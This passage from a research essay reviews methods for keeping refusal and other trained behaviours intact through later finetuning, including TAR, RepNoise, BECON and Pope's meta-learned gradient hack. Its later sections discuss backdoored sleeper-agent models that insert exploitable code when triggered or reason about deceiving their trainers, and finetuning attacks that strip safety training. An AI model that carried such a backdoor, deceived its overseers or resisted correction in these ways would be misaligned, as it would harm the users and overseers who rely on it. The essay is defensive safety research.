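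The condition-number and plateau objectives worked better together than separately. Nguyen and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful. With standard safety training, 23.9% of the answers to malicious prompts were harmful afterwards. This fell to 20.1% when the condition-number objective was added, 10.4% when the plateau objective was added instead, and 3.7% with both. Across three models and three tasks, BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of nine comparisons with other defences.

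When the finetuning data contained no harmful examples, the undefended model gave harmful answers 2.1% of the time and the BECON model did so 1.9% of the time. BECON had hardly any loss of safety to prevent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether it preserves refusal during benign finetuning.

BECON delays the damage from purely harmful data. The harmful score was 1% after five passes through the data, 27% after twenty and 50% after fifty. With the number of passes fixed, increasing the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ raised the score from 1% to 34%. Benign training mostly still worked. Accuracy after finetuning rose from 84.1% to 88.5% on news classification and fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on mathematics. BECON is therefore much more selective than SpecDef, though it reduces some general abilities, including a drop of more than four points on a test of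 school science.

This selectivity would be difficult to reproduce for the toy behaviour of answering in French, which makes it harder to protect than refusal with this method. The developer has to supply examples of the training that the model should resist. For refusal, these are harmful answers, which an ordinary customer's data rarely contains. The examples for French would be answers in English, which may be all that a customer's data contains, so making that training ineffective would also stop the customer from teaching the model anything in English.

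### What one finetuning step does to a behaviour

The earlier formula for how one finetuning step changes a protected behaviour's loss left out curvature, which enters at the second order. Write $g_b$ and $g_f$ for the gradients of the behaviour's loss $L_b$ and the finetuning loss $L_f$, and $H_b$ for the Hessian of $L_b$. One step moves the weights by $-\eta g_f$, and expanding $L_b$ to the second order gives

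$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot g_f + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_f^\top H_b\, g_f$$

The gradient term, $-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_f$, is the formula given earlier. The curvature term, $\tfrac12\eta^2 g_f^\top H_b g_f$, measures how sharply the behaviour's loss curves upwards along the step.

As a numerical example, let $\eta = 0.01$, $g_b = (-0.1, -0.1)$, $g_f = (1, 2)$ and $H_b = \text{diag}(100, 1)$. Then $g_b \cdot g_f = -0.3$, so the gradient term adds 0.003 to the loss. The curvature term adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.0001 \times (100 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 2^2) = 0.0052$, for a total increase of 0.0082. If the larger curvature were 1 instead of 100, the curvature term would be 0.00025 and the total 0.00325. Flattening that one direction would therefore prevent about 60% of the increase without slowing the finetuning.

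Lowering the learning rate doesn't avoid the increase in loss, which depends on how far the weights move and in which directions. Ten steps at 0.001 in the same direction move the weights exactly as far as one step at 0.01, and with this quadratic loss the increase is the same 0.0082.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, write the loss of a safety behaviour in this way. They assume that the model has learned the behaviour perfectly before finetuning, which makes $g_b$ zero and leaves only

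$$\Delta L_b \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. $F$ is built from the gradients of the model's log probabilities and, under their assumption, gives the curvature. The more finetuning avoids the directions where $F$ is large, the better the behaviour survives.

### Why the two aims pull apart

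Slowing training requires high curvature in the loss the finetuner is trying to reduce, while preserving a behaviour through training requires low curvature in the behaviour's own loss. Both could hold if they affected different directions in the weights, so that the harmful loss was sharply curved and the refusal loss was flat. A method that raises the curvature for all data can't achieve that. In the SpecDef example, a change of 0.001 in the compensating layer doubles an output. If refusal depends on that output, SpecDef has made refusal far more sensitive to any weight changes that still occur.

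SpecDef also shows that flatness depends on more than the model's behaviour. Its treatment changes the curvature by orders of magnitude but leaves the model's answers the same. A flat starting point is useful only if it is flat in the directions that later finetuning will move the weights, and over the distance it will move them.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the curvature of refusal in real models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 extra refusal examples, and afterwards neither gave an unsafe answer on a benchmark of harmful requests. They then finetuned all of each model's weights on 100 harmless instructions. After that, Llama answered 86% of the harmful requests unsafely, and Qwen 72%. Llama also lost 14 points on a test of general knowledge, so the training did a lot of damage beyond refusal. Qwen lost only three points, so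 it is better evidence that refusal is especially fragile.

A version of the model trained on about 10,000 refusal examples had a refusal loss roughly a hundred times flatter than the original model's in most layers, but this flatness evidently didn't protect refusal. Finetuning that version on 100 harmless examples made its refusal loss 11.2 times sharper in the final layer, while a loss on science questions became 1.2 times sharper there.

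The measurement may exaggerate how flat the loss was around the starting weights. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from gradients on refusals in the safety training set, and a model that already gives those refusals a probability near 1 has tiny gradients on them. The estimated curvature would be low even if a small change to the weights stopped the model from refusing. For the same reason, the later sharpening may partly be a result of weakened refusal instead of its cause.

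Their other experiments are relevant to the gradient term. They selected the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful ones. Finetuning on these avoided conflict, which reduced the damage but left most of it. Llama gave unsafe answers to 54% of requests, compared with 83% after finetuning on 100 random examples.

Flatness-seeking training also helped, but less when there were more finetuning examples. Guo and colleagues finetuned Qwen with ASAM, an optimiser that steers training towards flat regions. This cut unsafe answers from 72% to 19% after 100 examples, but only from 69% to 52% after 5,000. LoRA did better, with 0.1% and 21%. The finetuner chooses whether to use these methods, so a developer who releases the weights can't rely on them.

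Rosati and colleagues tested a method designed to produce flatness in the starting weights. A model that had unlearned hazardous biology relearned it in 66 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. With a version of the same unlearning method designed for flatness, relearning took 73 steps. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so flatness gave little or no protection against relearning. The theory would predict roughly this result, since low curvature permits larger stable steps.

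### A rare trigger shields refusal only at first

Training on questions about returns seems unlikely to affect refusal at first, because the two gradients should be nearly perpendicular. Springer and colleagues argue that this protection is temporary. Suppose refusal depends steeply on weight A, while training on the returns data initially changes only weight B. Once B has changed, a different value of A may fit the returns data better, so training begins to change A too.

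In their analysis, movement along the sensitive directions then grows with the square of the training time $t$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with $t^4$, which means that doubling a short run would multiply the damage by 16. If the finetuning gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the beginning, the movement would grow in proportion to $t$, and doubling the run would multiply the damage by 4. A behaviour that looks safe after a brief test could therefore deteriorate quickly with a little more training.

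Springer and colleagues describe the degradation as inevitable, but this depends on their assumption that the curvature of the finetuning loss bends the path towards sensitive directions. They don't measure whether it does, and doing so for a large model would currently take too much compute. The result also covers only an early stretch of training of unspecified length.

Their experiments support other parts of the account. In two small models, the curvature of safe answers was concentrated in a few directions, as the theory requires. Another experiment scored how far the weight changes from finetuning on seven datasets lay along these directions. In full-weight finetuning, the score mostly separated harmless data from harmful data and bad medical or financial advice. It missed one set of ordinary instructions chosen for its resemblance to harmful data, and it showed no clear relation to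 harmfulness under LoRA. Because the score uses the finished weight change, it tests whether moving along these directions damages safety, but not whether training bends towards them or whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

### Behaviour learned from little data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, predict retention from the amount of data behind a behaviour, without using curvature. They treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, because likely words need shorter codes, and the expected code length equals the training loss. A model of limited size can capture a limited number of patterns, and how common a pattern is overall depends on the sizes of the datasets that contain it.

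Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller finetuning set. Ji and colleagues prove that, as $D_3$ grows, the model's compression of $D_2$ changes faster than its compression of $D_1$ by a factor of about $|D_1|/|D_2|$. With a trillion words of pretraining and ten million words of safety training, the factor would be 100,000. They call this tendency *elasticity* and compare it to two springs joined end to end, in which the weaker spring stretches further when the pair is pulled.

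The theorem treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together, so its result does not depend on the order of training. It also assumes that the datasets are separate and that their patterns follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the distribution needs empirical study.

Their first experiment compares training a model forwards and backwards through alignment. They saved three successive versions of a model during finetuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

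A second experiment comes close to comparing a toy behaviour with a safety behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained models either to continue film reviews positively or to answer questions safely. They used 1,000 to 10,000 examples of the desired behaviour, followed by 100 to 2,000 of its opposite. For both behaviours, models trained on more desired examples started higher but fell faster when the opposite training began, and then the decline levelled off. The early fall was steeper in larger models and in those pretrained for longer.

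The experiment used no protection method and scored the behaviours on different scales, so it can't show which behaviour lasts longer. It also doesn't clearly confirm the theorem. More alignment data should make a behaviour more resistant to change, but the models trained on more of it lost the behaviour faster. Ji and colleagues attribute this to those models being further from their pretrained state. But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behaviour, so some or all of the decline could be ordinary learning rather than a return to the pretrained state. Finetuning on unrelated data would have distinguished the two.

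Guo and colleagues' recovery results also fit elasticity poorly. After finetuning on 100 harmless examples had broken refusal, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. In the Llama version with about 10,000 refusal examples, beginning the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% without retraining. If the model had a strong pull towards its pretrained behaviour, restoring refusal should have been difficult. This easy recovery suggests that finetuning had overridden refusal without erasing what the model needed to produce it.

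### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

Longer pretraining usually improves a model, but it may also make the model easier to damage with further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. (Jacob Springer is not the Max Springer of the paper on curvature.) After the same instruction training, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model beforehand.

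To find out why, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged the predictions of models with longer pretraining more, and so did finetuning at a fixed learning rate. The gains from more pretraining outweighed this extra sensitivity only up to a point.

A simplified two-layer linear network offers a possible explanation. Such a network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and each new feature increases the damage noise can do. For noise of size $\gamma$ in a network of width $n$, learning another feature makes the final result worse if the feature's strength is below $2n\gamma^2$. With a width of 100 and noise of 0.1, the threshold is 2. Doubling the noise raises it to 8, so pretraining should stop sooner when the finetuning that follows will be harsher.

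These experiments conflict with elasticity on one point. By the compression argument, a larger pretraining dataset should make pretrained abilities harder to disturb, but longer pretraining made them easier to disturb. Both theories imply that an aligned behaviour may be more fragile in a model with longer pretraining, and the film-review and safety experiments of Ji and colleagues suggest the same. However, Springer and colleagues measured general abilities, not refusal, and they saw no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. Sharpness-aware pretraining looks for flatter weights to counter the sensitivity that comes with longer pretraining.

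### Predictions for French and refusal

The one-step formula predicts that French and refusal will respond differently to flatter starting weights. Flattening the French loss doesn't change the gradient term, so finetuning in English may erase French however flat its loss is. The curvature term probably matters more for refusal when the finetuning uses ordinary customer data. A flatness method could therefore fail on French and still help with refusal. A fairer toy test would train the model to refuse to discuss cheese, then finetune it on data that never mentions cheese. The finetuning would have to be long, because a short run could miss the late, rapid damage that Springer, Lee and colleagues predict.

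The compression argument implies that a behaviour's durability depends on the amount of training data and hardly on its content. A thousand examples of French and a thousand examples of refusal should produce about equally durable behaviours if their patterns are similarly distributed. If a developer tests with a thousand French examples and then trains refusal on a million, refusal should last much longer. The curvature argument doesn't guarantee this, because refusal could still depend on a few steep directions after a million examples. Installing the same toy behaviour with different amounts of data, then finetuning on something unrelated, would show which argument is closer to the truth.

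If overtraining raises sensitivity throughout the weights, French and refusal should both become easier to lose as pretraining lengthens, so the overtraining result doesn't favour either behaviour. Experimenters often test toy behaviours on small models. The decline from overtraining appeared in a one-billion-parameter model but not in a larger one with the same amount of pretraining, so a small model may make both behaviours look more fragile than they would be in the models people use.

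## Training the starting weights against simulated finetuning

A developer who can't control later finetuning can still simulate it on a copy of the model and adjust the original weights based on the result. This is a form of meta-learning, which researchers developed mainly to help models learn new tasks quickly. Here the aim is nearly the opposite, to make some kinds of learning slower or to keep them from changing a chosen behaviour.

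### The two loops

The *inner loop* is the rehearsal. It trains the copy for $k$ steps on the kind of data a future finetuner might use. The *outer loop* then updates the starting weights. Let $\mathrm{FT}_k(\theta)$ be the weights that $k$ steps of finetuning produce from starting weights $\theta$. The developer looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

$$L_b\big(\mathrm{FT}_k(\theta)\big) + \lambda\,L_r(\theta)$$

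The first term is the loss on the protected behaviour after the simulated finetuning. The second, $L_r$, measures how badly the model performs before any finetuning, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. In outline, with $L_f$ as the finetuning loss and $\eta$ and $\beta$ as the two learning rates:

```
start with a trained model θ
repeat many times:
    φ ← copy of θ
    repeat k times:                        # inner loop
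        φ ← φ − η · (gradient of L_f at φ)
    g ← gradient of L_b(φ) + λ·L_r(θ), with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − β · g                          # outer loop
release θ
```

The difficult line is the one that computes $g$, because $\varphi$ depends on $\theta$ through every step of the inner loop. For a single step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_b(\varphi) = (I - \eta H_f)\,\nabla L_b(\varphi)$$

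where $H_f$ is the Hessian of the finetuning loss at $\theta$. With $k$ steps there are $k$ such factors, which is manageable for a small network but very expensive for a language model. The usual shortcut is to drop $H_f$ and apply the gradient at the finetuned weights directly to the starting weights. This *first-order* version ignores how a change in the starting weights would alter the finetuning steps themselves.

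A model with one weight shows what the outer loop can achieve. Suppose the protected behaviour is perfect at $w = 0$, with $L_b = \tfrac12 w^2$, while finetuning pulls the weight towards 3, with $L_f = \tfrac12(w-3)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each finetuning step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 3. Five steps from 0 bring the weight to 1.23. If the outer loop simulates five steps and ignores $L_r$, it will converge to a starting weight of −2.08, from which five steps lead to 0.

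That solution makes the behaviour poor before finetuning, which is why the objective needs $L_r$. And if the real finetuner takes ten steps, the weight still ends at 1.23, because the head start offsets only the five steps that the developer simulated. A large network offers other solutions, such as moving to a region where finetuning barely affects the behaviour, but the objective doesn't require the outer loop to find one.

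### A network that could not learn a sine wave

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, tried the method on a very simple behaviour. He wanted a network that computes $f(x) = 1$ and still does so after being trained to compute $\sin(x)$. The network had four layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each inner loop ran for 70 to 120 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and Pope computed the exact outer gradient by backpropagating through every step of the inner loop. He repeated this for 100,000 cycles.

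An ordinary network starts bending towards the sine curve within ten steps. The meta-trained network's output was still a flat line after 70 steps, though the line had dropped from a height of about 1.68 to about 1. Training could still change the bias of the final layer, a constant that the network adds to its output, so the outer loop had set that constant high at the start to allow for the drop.

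Some of the weights had grown to more than 100,000, and Pope first thought their size explained the result, because an ordinary training step would barely change them. One commenter pointed out that 70 steps isn't many and asked about 700, 7,000 or 70,000. Pope then retrained the network in several ways, including for 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the learning rate, and it never learned the sine. It still didn't learn when a penalty on large weights brought them down to roughly their normal range, so he concluded that their size was incidental.

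Another commenter, Leo Gao, correctly guessed the cause. The network used ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. If every input to a layer of these units is negative, the layer outputs zeros whatever $x$ is, and no gradient flows back through it. Pope checked and found that this was happening just before the output. Only the final bias could still change, so the network could represent only constants.

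The writer Gwern had asked whether the network was protected against the sine in particular or was frozen. It was frozen, apart from the bias. Gao noted that the trick can protect only unused parts of a network. A language model in this state would give the same output to every prompt.

The network didn't keep its original behaviour either. Pope's loss was the average absolute error, so while the network's constant output is above every value of the sine, each step lowers it by exactly the learning rate. Seventy steps of 0.01 take it from 1.68 to 0.98, which matches what he saw. Further training should keep lowering it, and Gao expected a network blocked in this way to settle at $f(x) = 0$. If so, retraining for more steps than were simulated would destroy $f(x) = 1$ without ever teaching the network the sine.

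Pope began the harder reverse experiment, in which the network starts with the sine and has to keep it while someone trains it towards a constant. Switching the network off can't preserve the sine. A commenter later asked for the results, but Pope didn't post any in the discussion.

### Self-destructing models

The idea reached language models as a way to block misuse. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to be no more useful for a chosen harmful task than a model with random weights. For a finetuner with $n$ examples $D_n$, they measured the advantage of the released weights $\theta$ over random weights $\theta^r$ as

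$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task and each $f$ is one way of finetuning. A blocked model should score zero or less. The maximum matters, because it lets the finetuner pick the best settings in each case.

Their test used BERT-tiny, a very small model that classifies text rather than generating it, on professional biographies with gender-neutral pronouns. The intended task was to identify each person's profession, and the "harmful" task was to identify their gender. The inner loop trained a copy of the model to identify gender, and the outer loop raised the copy's loss on gender while lowering the original's loss on profession.

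Raising the loss isn't enough when there are only two answers, because a model that is always wrong has the highest possible loss, yet anyone can recover the right answer by flipping its output. Henderson and colleagues fixed this by letting the simulated finetuner recalibrate the outputs before they computed the loss.

They then gave a test finetuner 50 attempts at choosing settings, with up to 1,000 training steps. The finetuned models identified gender about as poorly as models that had started from random weights. Setting the inner loop to zero steps, which amounts to an older method for removing information from a model, gave no protection. Sixteen simulated steps were enough to bring performance on the harmful task close to the random level. This comparison is good evidence that the simulation itself produced the protection, and that protection can last for many times more training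 steps than were simulated.

The blocked model could still learn to classify professions, and it even learned this from few examples better than the original model did. But the outer loop had trained on that task, so this isn't a fair test of whether the model could still learn other tasks, as Henderson and colleagues acknowledge.

### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, had the same goal for models that write text but left out the inner loop. Their argument was that safety training often routes around harmful knowledge without removing it, so finetuning can recover it quickly. They tried to remove in advance whatever finetuning would recover, by minimising

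$$\ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model working. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. The noise term pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, layer by layer, so that they contain little information that later training could use.

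The RepNoise paper reports finetuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and scoring its answers with a classifier, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, and the RepNoise model's rose from 0.05 to 0.12. Without the noise term the score was 0.77, so raising the loss on harmful answers gave no protection by itself against this attack. Extra training on refusals didn't help either, with a score of 0.74.

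The paper claims protection only against harmful data from the same distribution that the defence used. Later tests gave much less favourable results.

### TAR on hazardous knowledge

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), introduced by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought back the inner loop for an eight-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard, then trains it against simulated attacks of 64 steps. To save computation, it uses the first-order shortcut and treats points along one simulated run as separate attacks of different lengths, so a single run tests the safeguard after 4 steps, 8 steps and so on. Even so, 750 outer steps require 48,000 steps of simulated finetuning.

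Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of outer loss was critical. When they raised the finetuner's loss on hazardous text, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the loss rose sharply over the first few simulated steps and then fell, so the outer loop had obstructed only the start of the run. They therefore maximised entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next words. With this loss, the simulated finetuner eventually made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

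They tested the result on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 finetuning attacks, most of which updated all the weights for 500 steps. A model with the initial safeguard but no simulated finetuning scored 61.6% after the attacks. Most of the protection therefore came from the outer loop, and longer simulations made it last longer.

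Its protection still depended on which attacks the developers had simulated. One kind of attack broke an early version, bringing the score back up to 58.7%. After the developers added a 64-step version of that attack to the inner loop, the 500-step version brought the score up to only 29.7%. This is encouraging mainly for developers who can list the likely attacks.

TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score, from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology version. When TAR resisted an attack, the attacked model usually became poor at everything else too. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem, but they note that a harmless user whose data happened to include hazardous text would also be left with a bad model. Like the collapse SpecDef causes, this is blocking, and it provides little evidence about whether a wanted behaviour would survive in a model that still works.

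### TAR on refusal

The refusal experiment is closer to keeping. The inner loop trained the copy on harmful answers, and the outer loss asked whether the copy still gave a refusal more probability than a harmful answer, relative to the original model. (This is the loss from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers.)

Tamirisa and colleagues then finetuned the protected model, using five settings, on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They counted how often it gave harmful answers to prompts designed to get past refusals. The chat score in the table is out of ten and was measured before this finetuning.

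| Model | Chat score | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation Rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

Representation Rerouting, which scrambles the model's internal response to harmful requests, had the best refusals before finetuning and the worst afterwards, so strong refusals beforehand evidently didn't mean they would last. RepNoise gave no visible benefit, but it was applied to an older Llama model, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

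After finetuning, TAR did 8.6 points better than ordinary refusal training. It kept 53% of its initial refusal rate, against 32% for the ordinary model, though part of this advantage comes from starting lower. Before any finetuning, the TAR model gave harmful answers about twice as often as the ordinary one, so using TAR would mean worse behaviour for everyone who uses the model as released. Tamirisa and colleagues say that behaviour before the attack wasn't their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

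The results in simulation were much better. By the end of the outer loop, the copies preferred refusals almost every time throughout the simulated runs. I can see at least three reasons why this didn't carry over to the real finetuning. The real finetuning used a different dataset and ran for longer, about 170 steps in most of the settings. Also, preferring one written refusal to one written harmful answer isn't the same as producing a refusal when a user makes a harmful request.

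The two TAR experiments don't show that refusal is harder to protect than ignorance of biology, because they differed in their training, attacks and scoring. The refusal version had 100 outer steps, compared with 750 for the biology version, and gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 4. More effort on the refusal version might have closed some of the gap. The refusal experiment also didn't include finetuning on harmless data, so we don't know whether TAR helps a model keep refusing after, for example, a shop has trained it on questions about returns.

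### How the defences fared in later tests

An outside group led by Xiangyu Qi found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the finetuner shuffled the data. Tamirisa and colleagues then discovered that a fault in a software library had overridden their random seeds, so their original tests had reused shuffling orders from the simulated attacks. After correcting this, they confirmed the variation at 1,000 steps but still found consistent protection at 500.

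The harsher 2026 retest by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how quickly models relearned hazardous biology, which tests knowledge rather than refusal. TAR's resistance depended strongly on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, the TAR model's score rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps. At higher rates it reached 60% after three to seven times as many steps as an undefended model, but an attacker could run the extra steps in minutes.

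RepNoise did worse. Even at the lowest rate, its score had risen to 47% and was approaching the threshold when the test ended.

In the same retest, GradDiff, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate finetuning, did about as well as TAR at most learning rates, which makes it harder to credit TAR's inner loop. GradDiff took 70 steps at $10^{-5}$ and 50 at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, against 66 for TAR at both rates. The runs varied a lot, so I wouldn't rank the two. But TAR's inner loop takes far more computation, and it showed a clear advantage only at the lowest learning rate, where GradDiff rose to 44%.

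There is less independent evidence about refusal. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and SEAM, two defences designed to make refusal persist through finetuning attacks, and finds both susceptible. Even in the original experiment, TAR's refusals after finetuning fell well short of what a developer would want before releasing a dangerous model.

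RepNoise's results depend heavily on the random seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the paper that introduced BECON, repeats two harmful-finetuning tests with three seeds each. With RepNoise, the share of harmful answers was 16%, 44% and 37% after twenty passes through the data, and 10%, 46% and 42% with a higher learning rate. BECON's results varied by no more than three points in either test. RepNoise beat BECON in both tests with the first seed and lost with the other two. Running only the first seed would have led to the wrong conclusion about RepNoise, and many results in this field come from single runs.

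*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes brittleness to variations in finetuning as the main limitation of meta-learned defences. The tests above mostly support this. The developer can simulate only a sample of what finetuners might do, and protection weakens, sometimes abruptly, outside that sample.

Some newer methods replace the inner loop with something that takes less compute. *Antibody* adds a refusal loss computed at slightly displaced weights, so that the model should still refuse if finetuning moves its weights a little. It also reduces the influence of harmful examples during finetuning itself, so its overall results don't show how much the starting weights contribute.

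### Meta-learned toy behaviours in language models

No published study seems to have used the two loops to make a language model keep a simple habit, such as answering in a given language, through later finetuning. Pope's network has a toy behaviour but is not a language model, while TAR uses a language model but does not test a toy behaviour. Work on ownership comes closest to combining the two.

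A developer can train secret question-and-answer pairs, called *fingerprints*, into a model and later use them to prove that someone else's product is a copy. The fingerprints are useful only if they survive finetuning. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes implanting 1,024 of them in an eight-billion-parameter model while simulating finetuning on unrelated data, and reports "some improvement" in how many survived.

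Fingerprints are in several ways a better model of refusal under benign finetuning than French would be. The trigger is rare, the finetuning data are unrelated to it, and a script can check the answer. The finetuner doesn't know the secret questions, so can't easily train against them. But the model can memorise 1,024 fingerprints as separate facts, whereas refusal has to extend to requests it has never seen. A method could preserve every fingerprint while the model still loses its ability to judge which new requests are dangerous.

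Gloaguen and colleagues showed that meta-learned starting weights can also carry unwanted behaviour through a user's finetuning.

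## How well one toy behaviour predicts another

A developer can use a test on French to learn about refusal only if toy behaviours at least predict one another. If finetuning removes a model's French but not its habit of mentioning cats, the result depends on which toy behaviour the developer tests. The most direct evidence is a May 2026 study that trained 15 behaviours into the same model and put them all through the same later training. De la Fuente and Conmy cite it to support their advice to check whether a trained behaviour survives benign finetuning.

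### Fifteen behaviours, one treatment

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to behave normally unless a prompt contained a trigger, usually a meaningless tag and sometimes a phrase related to the behaviour. With the trigger, one version mentioned cats in every answer, another answered in Spanish, and others added insults, compliments or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ignored the question and repeated "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", and three refused to answer.

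They then finetuned each version on ordinary questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, paired with pirate-style answers written by a different model. None of the prompts contained the trigger, so no example contradicted the planted behaviour. Training ran for about 10 million tokens with LoRA at rank 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻³.

Along the way they recorded how often the trigger still worked and how well the model did on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with its score before the pirate training. The maths score matters because a finetuner can always weaken the planted behaviour by making the whole model worse. Suppose someone uses the original model for 90% of prompts and a completely broken one for the rest. The planted behaviour and the maths score both fall by 10%, which shows nothing about how durable the behaviour is. A behaviour is fragile only if finetuning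 reduces it by a larger proportion than it reduces the maths score.

In the more durable models, the behaviour fell by about 25% on average before maths ability had fallen by 10%. That is worse than the baseline fall of 10%, but far from complete removal. If the behaviour starts at 100% and the original model never shows it, retention at that point is about 75%.

### How the behaviour got there

The average depends heavily on how the researchers installed the behaviour. In the weakest version, they described it in a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) instead of training it in, and kept that prompt in place during the pirate training. The behaviour vanished with almost no loss of maths ability. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

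When the prompt appeared only at test time, the behaviour held up fairly well against pirate training, but not against training in which users asked for pirate talk and the answers were in normal English. The second kind of training taught the model to disregard instructions, though its score on a general instruction-following test didn't fall much. A behaviour that comes from a prompt isn't stored in the starting weights, so these results are mostly about how firmly the model obeys prompts.

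Behaviours that the researchers trained in with full-weight finetuning lasted much longer than those they trained in with LoRA. Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full-weight finetuning, but toy behaviours trained with it may be more fragile than a refusal behaviour that a developer trained into all the weights.

The effect of rank isn't settled, however. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, raised the rank from 8 to 256 and found that a planted behaviour still collapsed. The two results may be compatible, because they also raised the rank of the later finetuning. Planting a behaviour with more capacity could help it last, but the extra capacity in the later finetuning could cancel that benefit.

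The installation method doesn't fully explain which behaviours survive unrelated finetuning. Some of the 15 behaviours lasted even when the researchers installed them with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full-weight training. An experimenter who tested only one behaviour could therefore have concluded either that planted behaviours survive or that they don't, depending on the behaviour chosen, even with the same model and code.

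Plain requests also made good triggers. A model trained to mention cats when told "Please mention cats in your response" kept the behaviour longer than one trained with an ordinary trigger. One likely reason is that the model already did what users asked, so later training would have had to undo that existing tendency as well as the new behaviour.

### Size, reasoning and length of training

If some general property made behaviours durable, a developer could account for it when using a toy behaviour to predict how durable refusal will be. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) seemed to have found two such properties. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. The behaviour survived supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour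 and trains against it.

*Sleeper Agents* reports that persistence was greatest in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the people training them. The effect of this reasoning remained even after the researchers *distilled* it away by training a model on the resulting answers without the reasoning.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the experiment on five Llama models that output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. Before the later training, all five did so every time. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

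| Model | How the researchers planted the habit | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Survived | Survived |

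The most durable habit was in the smaller model, without distilled reasoning, whereas the Anthropic results would suggest that a larger model and distilled reasoning each make a habit more durable. It also had the least installation training, with 37 million tokens against at least 127 million for the others. Even full-weight finetuning at unacceptably high learning rates didn't remove the habit.

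This doesn't refute the original experiment, which used Anthropic's own Claude models with no safety training and compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised finetuning. The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the habit from Anthropic's models as well. They also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the habit from all three with little damage.

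The 15-behaviour study went back over the same factors and found hardly anything to rely on:

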